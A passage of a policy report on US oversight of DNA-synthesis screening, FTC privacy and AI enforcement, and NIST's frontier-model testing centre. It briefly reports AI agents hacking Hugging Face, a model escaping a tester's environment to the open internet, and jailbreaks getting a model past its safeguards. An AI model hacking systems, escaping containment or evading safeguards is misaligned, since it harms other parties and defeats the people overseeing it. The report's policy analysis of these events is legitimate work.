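| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Funding condition | Institutions with federal life-science funding | Replaced |
| Pandemic-pathogen framework, 2017 | Funding condition | Applicants for health department money | Replaced |
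| Merged policy, 2024 | Funding condition | Federally funded research | Replaced |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Executive order and funding condition | Institutions with federal life-science funding | In force, with agencies still putting it into effect |
| DNA-synthesis screening policy, November 2026 | Executive order and funding condition | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |

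NIH is also rewriting its general safety guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old and cover work with altered genetic material. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend them to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed in October.

### A board outside the funding agencies

Some members of Congress want to take the final say over funding high-risk life-science research away from the agencies that fund it. In March 2025 Senator Rand Paul introduced a bill to create an independent board whose approval agencies would need before funding such research, and a companion bill was introduced in the House. GAO's 2026 report listed both bills as still proposals that January.

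The July policy carries out part of this proposal by executive action. Its review body serves every agency, as the proposed board would, but it can only make recommendations, and a future president could abolish it.

Scientists' objections to the existing reviews would apply to a board too. The board would need reviewers who understand the experiments and have no stake in them, but in a small field many of the best-qualified people hold grants of their own. A binding veto would also make the board's mistakes more harmful, because an agency could not overrule it if an outbreak made a blocked project urgent. The bills deal with federal funding, so a board would not oversee private laboratories.

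### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can order DNA with a sequence they specify. Companies that make the DNA can screen orders by checking whether the sequence matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Companies began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s, a few years after researchers synthesized poliovirus, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

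Under a funding condition the White House set in April 2024, federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened their orders. The May 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace these rules as well, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new version came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy. Scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep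 records for at least eight years. New machines for use in laboratories may run only jobs that the software has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

The government thus uses its grants to influence companies that receive none. A supplier that wants university customers has to be certified, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market-access rules could spread screening abroad in the same way, without a treaty. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for certification, and can charge less than certified suppliers.

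The policy also makes any breach relevant to whether the government should have paid the grant. A university that falsely certifies its compliance therefore risks liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, as well as the loss of its next grant.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its work in the short time allowed. Gronvall noted that the policy encourages manufacturers to take back older DNA-making machines but does not require it. 王 (2026) reports both comments in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. NIST, which also tests frontier AI models, now has to write the screening standards, maintain the database of dangerous sequences and try to defeat suppliers' defences. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", so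 NIST could lawfully do very little if Congress provides no money.

Many of the companies that would have to screen want a law that covers everyone. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA-synthesis companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for such a law in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A year earlier, ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that companies would invest less in screening if each administration could change the rules. It proposed a statute that would make screening permanent but let agencies update the technical requirements. Congress did not let agencies update the Select Agent Program's 60-day limit.

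AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to American customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August 2026. NTI wants the two chambers to agree on a single text and pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

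## Privacy: a consumer-protection agency and dedicated authorities

Most American privacy oversight began inside an agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whereas Congress and the White House ordered the oversight of chemicals and pathogens. The FTC enforces competition and consumer-protection law across most of the economy, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law for it to enforce. Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices to Section 5 of the FTC Act in 1938, and in the late 1990s the agency's lawyers began bringing privacy cases under that ban without any change to its wording.

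This is conversion from below, by the officials who apply a rule. A government can also convert a rule from above, as the US government did with export controls in 2026. The privacy case fits Hacker's grid because Congress could not agree on a new law, but the old one was loose enough for officials to extend it to privacy.

Europe assigned privacy oversight to specialised authorities, and California created one in 2020. Both consumer-protection and dedicated privacy regulators have since acted against AI companies.

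### From broken promises to weak security

A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

The FTC began its privacy enforcement with companies that broke their own promises. Websites in the 1990s posted privacy policies, mostly by choice. In 1998 the agency accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing on members' information after promising not to do so without permission. Breaking such a promise was an ordinary deception, like a false claim on a food label.

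The agency then applied the same reasoning to security. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality but exposed the email addresses of 669 people who received reminders about their medication. In 2005 the FTC went further and acted without a broken promise. It accused BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of stores, of protecting customers' card details so poorly that the practice was itself unfair. Companies now had a duty to protect data even if they had promised nothing, although Congress had never voted on such a duty.

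### How settlements came to work like case law

After more than fifteen years of this enforcement, courts had issued almost no rulings on it, because nearly every company had settled. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the settlements nevertheless work much like judges' decisions.

The FTC investigates a company and drafts a complaint listing the alleged violations. The company usually settles because it can do so without admitting fault and avoid the costs and bad publicity of a lawsuit. The FTC then publishes the complaint along with an order, which often lasts 20 years. Privacy lawyers at other companies read both and advise their clients to avoid the practices the agency objected to. Because companies rely on the earlier settlements, the FTC has reason to be consistent, but each new complaint can go a little further than the last. Hoofnagle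 called this work the most important regulation of information privacy in the United States, in a book that Tushnet (2016) reviewed in *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy*.

*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* disputes the comparison with case law, arguing that the FTC's process differs so much from a lawsuit that it probably produces different rules from those courts would have developed. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint at a hearing in April 2026, saying that companies settle to avoid a damaging public fight and that the resulting orders "read more like legislation" (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). The objection has force because a company under investigation is poorly placed to argue for the interests of others who will later follow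 its settlement.

In *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection*, Hartzog and Solove (2014) discussed two companies that chose to fight the FTC, the hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the ban on unfair practices did not cover computer security, and that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments, noting that the FTC's earlier complaints could have helped Wyndham see what was expected.

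The largest penalty came four years later, in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year, and to set up a privacy committee on its board. The company had been under an FTC order since 2012, and the agency concluded that it had broken the order by misleading users about their control over their data. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

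### The limits of a borrowed power

The FTC could fine Facebook because the company was already under an order. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though Congress has made exceptions through specific laws, such as the 1998 act on children's privacy online. In 2026 the agency settled with the dating services Match and OkCupid over the sharing of users' data. At the April hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the companies had paid nothing and that the FTC had only ordered them not to deceive people again. A penalty that starts with the second violation gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster that could happen only once.

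The FTC ordered the laboratory LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme after a file with information on about 9,300 patients had been available on a file-sharing network. In 2018, the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the lapse was unfair but threw out the order, because an instruction to be reasonable was too vague for a judge to enforce. The FTC later wrote more detailed orders. An order to take reasonable precautions with a frontier model could fail for the same reason, but a precise order would be harder to write than one for data security because officials would need to know which precautions work.

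The Supreme Court removed another power in 2021. For about forty years the FTC had used Section 13(b) of its statute to recover most of the money it returned to fraud victims, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* the justices held unanimously that the section did not authorise such payments. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency accepted the ruling as correct and asked Congress to restore the power. Cantwell said the FTC had returned more than $11 billion between 2016 and 2020 but $2 billion since the ruling. Cruz said it had returned more than $3.2 billion in the past year alone. The two totals conflict unless the senators were counting different things, so they are a poor measure of the ruling's effect.

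Staffing was a problem even before these defeats. The agency twice gave Congress comparisons of its staffing with that of European authorities, as The Hill reported in *FTC says it only has 40 employees overseeing privacy and data security* and WSGR Data Advisor in *FTC Outlines Potential Changes to Enhance Privacy and Security Enforcement Efforts* (2020).

| FTC's report to Congress | FTC privacy and security staff | UK authority | Irish authority |
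|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40 | About 500 | About 110 |
| 2020 | 40–45 | 700 | About 180 |

The comparison is imperfect because Britain's authority also handles freedom of information, and Ireland's supervises many American technology companies for the whole European Union. Even so, Britain, with about a fifth of America's population, had at least 15 times as many staff.

The FTC's privacy lawyers also work in an agency with many duties that are more visible than theirs. The agency received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress has made it responsible for enforcing the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a request, intimate images published without consent. The FTC calls this work a high priority and has been looking for people with the skills to do it. Both duties produce countable results, which draw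 effort away from prevention in the multitask model.

### Authorities that specialise in privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Every member state has an independent authority to enforce it, with powers the FTC lacks. The authority can order a company to stop using personal data. It can also fine a company for a first violation, and fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can act against a company that uses personal data without a legal basis, whether or not the company has promised anything.

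The main weakness has been in cross-border cases. The authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead. For Meta, Google and several others, that country is Ireland, so the Irish authority handles many of the largest cases while the other authorities wait for its draft decision.

A complaint about Facebook shows how a dedicated privacy authority can go wrong. An Austrian privacy group, noyb, filed it on the day the GDPR took effect, arguing that the company had no valid legal basis for personalised advertising. The Irish authority's draft decision accepted Facebook's main argument and proposed a fine of at most €36 million. Other authorities objected, and their joint board overruled Ireland. The final decision, announced in January 2023, fined the company €210 million. The case took more than four and a half years, although the Irish authority had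 no trade or consumer-fraud work to handle as well. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, which apply from April 2027.

In California, by contrast, voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which guaranteed it at least $10 million a year. The measure lets the legislature amend the privacy law only in ways that further its purpose. This makes the law easier to strengthen than to weaken, which is an unusual way to resolve the conflict between the two aims of permanence.

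The agency still had to hire staff and write rules. It announced its first penalty under the main privacy law in March 2025, when Honda was fined $632,500. California's attorney general, an older office that had enforced the state's earlier privacy law since 2020, won $1.2 million from the retailer Sephora in 2022. For the first few years the existing office was the more effective enforcer, as supporters of using existing institutions would expect.

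Specialisation did not protect the new agency from political pressure either. It drafted broad rules on automated decisions, then narrowed them in 2025 after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected. The final rules mostly cover decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They are rules for narrow AI and include no test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

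Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, first showed how quickly a privacy regulator could act against a general-purpose AI system. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made the service unavailable in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. The Garante needed no new law and did not have to prove its case in court first.

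The full investigation took far longer, and the Garante did not announce its €15 million fine against OpenAI until December 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not tell people enough about it. The Garante also ordered a public information campaign.

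Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court also annulled the campaign order, according to WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice from a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but it did not clear the company of the violations.

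OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach occurred. It made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data in February 2024, about nine months before the Garante's decision. A company can therefore change regulators during an investigation, and a slow authority risks losing the case. The emergency order still had more practical effect than the fine, since the annulment came nearly three years after the block and could not undo the changes OpenAI had made to get its service back.

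### The FTC's AI cases

The FTC started by pursuing companies for false claims about what their AI products could do. In comments for the policy group TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) cites the cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", and Evolv sold scanners that were supposed to detect weapons at school entrances. Workado claimed that its software identified AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53 per cent accurate on ordinary text. Such cases suit the agency well because a test can show that the advertisement is wrong.

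A harder case concerned Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that offering this feature was unfair. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that the agency had not shown the necessary injury and should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr that December. One reason was that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. This reasoning would exclude many cases about dangerous capabilities in frontier AI, since the same model can design vaccines and help to design pathogens.

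At the April 2026 hearing, Ferguson said the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". By then, only two of the agency's five seats were filled, both by Republicans. President Trump had fired the two Democrats, and a third Republican had left for another government job.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use for Section 5's ban on deception. A presidential order had told the agency to say how Section 5 applies when developers alter a model's answers to comply with state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC argued in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a developer might deceive customers by steering answers in ways they would not expect, even to obey a law such as Colorado's AI act.

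The privacy group EPIC (2026) called this an impermissible attempt to stop states from protecting consumers. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, in Tech Policy Press, found that the statement took an aggressive view of deception but made no serious argument that federal law overrides state AI laws. A president who wanted fewer state AI laws had turned to a consumer-protection agency for an argument against them. This is a case of distortion, made possible by the same looseness in Section 5 that allowed the FTC to protect privacy.

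### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, reports that the agency also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July OpenAI had disclosed that more than 1,000 of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked the software-sharing platform Hugging Face. The hacking may not have prompted the investigation, because officials gave differing accounts of when it began, and one said it began before the incident.

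On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, among other subjects (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them.

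Within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, an agency with no AI statute was able to use an existing power to compel two of the leading developers to hand over internal records. By the end of October, it had not accused either company of breaking the law, and Ferguson still opposed new AI legislation for the time being.

Chairman Ferguson does hold developers responsible for what their agents do. At a Reuters event in September, he compared an agent to a tool and said that nobody would blame the tool for following instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the Rytr dissent, though Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

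### What deception and privacy rules can reach

A consumer-protection agency can clearly act on some safety failures. If a developer tells customers that its model failed every test of whether it could help build a biological weapon, and its own records show otherwise, the statement is deceptive if it would matter to customers. The FTC may not need to understand the biology in depth, because it can compare the public claim with the internal test report. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the agency could also enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House on 29 September. This would follow the reasoning of the GeoCities case, in which a company could not lawfully mislead people about keeping a promise it had made voluntarily.

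Rules against deception may also fail to stop a developer that is honest about its model's dangers. In its proposed statement on accuracy, the FTC acknowledges that a company may be able to avoid deception by describing its model's aims honestly. By the same logic, a developer that openly warned customers that its model could help them make a weapon would deceive nobody, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

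The ban on unfair practices might cover some of these cases, because it does not require a false statement. Wyndham was answerable for its weak security even though criminals stole the data. But the injury must be likely, and catastrophic risks often combine a small probability with enormous harm. The FTC argued in the LabMD case that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. In a preliminary ruling in 2016, the Eleventh Circuit considered this an unreasonable reading of "likely", but its final decision left the question open. If other courts adopt the preliminary ruling's reading, the agency could not use unfairness against a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, regardless of the possible death toll.

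The table applies these rules to four situations.

| Situation | FTC: deception | FTC: unfairness | GDPR authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer falsely tells customers that a model cannot help build weapons | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A developer truthfully discloses that it can | No | Only if injury is likely and outweighs the benefits | No |
| An unreleased model hacks another company | Only if the developer had misled customers about its safeguards | Possibly | If personal data are involved |
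| A developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis | Only if it misled people | Possibly | Yes |

European authorities can act earlier than the FTC usually can, because the GDPR applies to training a model on personal data, even if the developer never releases the model. But whether a model was trained on personal data has little to do with how dangerous it is. The GDPR covers a harmless chatbot trained on social media posts but may not cover a model trained only on genetic sequences from viruses. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was able to block ChatGPT within days of a privacy breach, but it would have had no comparable ground for acting on evidence that the model could design a toxin.

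Relying on promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. A developer that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the FTC more to enforce than a competitor that publishes none. Companies can make their commitments vaguer in response, and a law that only forbids deception does not stop them. A legislature could remove the advantage of publishing less by requiring every frontier developer to publish its safety plans and test results, which the FTC could check against the developer's records.

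## Frontier model testing inside the US standards agency

The FTC can compare a developer's claims with the developer's own test results, but someone outside the company has to test the model to find out whether those tests were any good. In the United States, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this. NIST is a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate. The centre, which has had three names since 2023, can test models and publish advice, but it cannot make a company hand over or change a model.

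### What NIST could offer

NIST has worked on measurement since 1901. Laboratories buy its reference materials to calibrate their instruments, and its staff help industry write technical standards. Since about 2000, it has also tested face-recognition programs that companies send it, running them on photographs the companies have not seen and publishing the error rates. Testing a language model takes other skills, but NIST already knew how to design a fair test. It also had good relations with companies, which had little to fear from it because it could not fine them.

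The other advantage was speed. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST, without Congress having to pass anything. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published the results of a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and in most cases the model answered requests it should have refused.

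All this took about a year. But an agreement binds only a company that chooses to sign it. The agency tests a model only when the developer consents or releases the model for anyone to download.

### How the mission changed

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department could keep it running without the order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

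| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Risks named | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
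| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not a stated aim | Compare them with American ones and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards |
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

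The change affected work on catastrophic risk less than the new name suggests. The mission still included tests for hacking and weapons, and some of what Lutnick dropped, such as individual rights, is more relevant to rules for narrow AI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis by the AI news publication Transformer, cites two sources who said the centre was still testing frontier models as it always had.

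The new list of risks leaves out the loss of human control over an AI system. The centre can still study it, because the words "such as" introduce the list. But a director who preferred not to could argue that the risk isn't "demonstrable", since nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control before one happens.

The added tasks also gave the centre an interest in the success of the companies it tests, much like the Atomic Energy Commission's interest in nuclear power. A NIST presentation in March 2026 listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None mentions biological weapons or loss of control. These are only slide headings, and the centre does test models on biology, but they suggest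 which results its superiors wanted most.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned more work, including an instruction to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publish the results (quoted in Khanna's 2026 letter to Lutnick). The plan also gave NIST, including the centre, a role in preparing the country for AI failures that disrupt important services, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

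The centre was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but President Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA web page since updated, cites the order as the reason for changing NASA's vocabulary.

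The centre's mission barely changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same sentence as the 2025 text, which Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page reproduces, except that "SI" replaces "AI". It also lists the same six tasks. The 2025 announcement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on standards, but the current text refers only to NIST staff.

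### Testing a Chinese model

CAISI's fullest recent public test is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI staff ran it on their own cloud servers, so they needed nothing from Z.ai.

They measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for up to 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running an attacker's own code.

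The staff also ran several programming tests. In PortBench, a private benchmark the centre built, a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. SWE-Bench Verified is a public benchmark in which a model fixes bugs in well-known open-source software. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
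|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| PortBench (private) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. The model came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on the public programming benchmark but trailed it by 36 on the private one. Developers may train models on problems from public benchmarks, deliberately or not. That could help explain the difference, though the two benchmarks also involve different work. Still, a government that relied on developers' own scores would have had a more favorable picture of GLM-5.2.

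The model's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording was not overtly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it could not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The centre may have had better evidence that it did not publish.

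The hacking and programming scores for the American models come from versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without some of the safeguards in the public releases. A tester without access to these versions can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. But a centre that gets this access through companies' voluntary cooperation has a reason not to upset them.

In July 2026 the American and British testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a more advanced model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna's letter quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August, according to the letter, Kimi K3 escaped from another tester's environment and reached the open internet. The American and British testers could warn people about the model but could not make Moonshot change it.

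### A partial halt in publication

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Some reports still came out. The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint findings on Kimi K3 also came out that month. Both reports were about Chinese models, and the GLM-5.2 assessment included American models only for comparison.

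Even the reports on Chinese models covered less than before. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship, although the president's plan had asked for them. The assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on the subject.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already asked two White House officials to let the centre resume publishing, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In the letter, Budd (2026) argued that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks. His argument is about competitiveness, but a safety advocate would make the same request.

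Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skill could help criminals choose their tools. But publication is one of the few ways a centre without enforcement powers can put pressure on a company. If the centre reports only to officials, its findings have an effect only when those officials use them.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Being part of the department that issued the order did not guarantee the centre influence over it.

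On 24 November 2026, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), an invitation to comment on draft guidance by 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving two similar groups the same task, letting only one use the model, and comparing the results. This tests danger more directly than counting how many sensitive questions a model answers. According to NIST's news page, the centre has also issued recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

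Companies can ignore this guidance, but a regulator could later make it binding, as OSHA did with industry fire codes. NIST would then influence company behaviour without becoming a regulator. The binding version could go out of date, as OSHA's did, and this would happen much sooner with AI testing methods.

### Budget and leadership

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one because it also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan is spread over two years, which brings the American total for the year to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

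Even so, Transformer reports that people in Washington rate the centre's technical talent among the best in the government, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI. This counts against the prediction that an older agency can't attract AI experts. But the centre may still have too few of them, and its staff is less than a third the size of the British institute's.

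The centre has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November. In May the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

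The acting director also runs all of NIST and so has many other responsibilities, now including the DNA-screening standards. The multitask model would therefore predict dilution. But NIST's other work does not explain Burns's removal or the order to stop publishing. Those decisions came from above NIST and look more like distortion.

### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to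 a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now affect judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June give the second view some support, because the centre was then too far from the people making the decision. Cairncross took part in the White House discussions about Anthropic's models, so staff who report to him may have a better chance of being heard. But by November the White House's greater involvement had not brought a larger budget or a permanent director, and the publishing halt had begun roughly two months after Lutnick's invitation. Informal reporting also makes it hard to know who changed or delayed a finding, because no rule sets out who may do so.

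Outsiders have also struggled to get information from the White House. In November Cairncross's office refused to release key documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had agreed in September to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project.

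### The British institute

In 2023 Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI inside its new science and technology ministry rather than a standards agency. The government recruited researchers from universities and AI companies, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

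The British institute also lacks the power to stop a release and depends on companies for early access, but it seems to have had more effect. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The comparison is imperfect, because the American centre may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish. Still, the British results show that developers will let a government body without legal powers look for weaknesses and will credit it for those it finds.

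The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director in 2025 came from the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The institute is at least as close to the centre of government as its American counterpart, so closeness alone can't explain the American body's troubles. The two differ more clearly in funding, staff numbers and freedom to publish.

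It is uncertain how much of this comes from building a new unit, because the American centre was also a new unit inside an older department, with its own staff and at first no other mission. If Britain had given its institute $10 million a year and removed its director after four days, the choice of ministry would probably not have saved it.

### Writing the centre into law

No statute defines the centre's tasks, so a Commerce Secretary can rename it, change its mission or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

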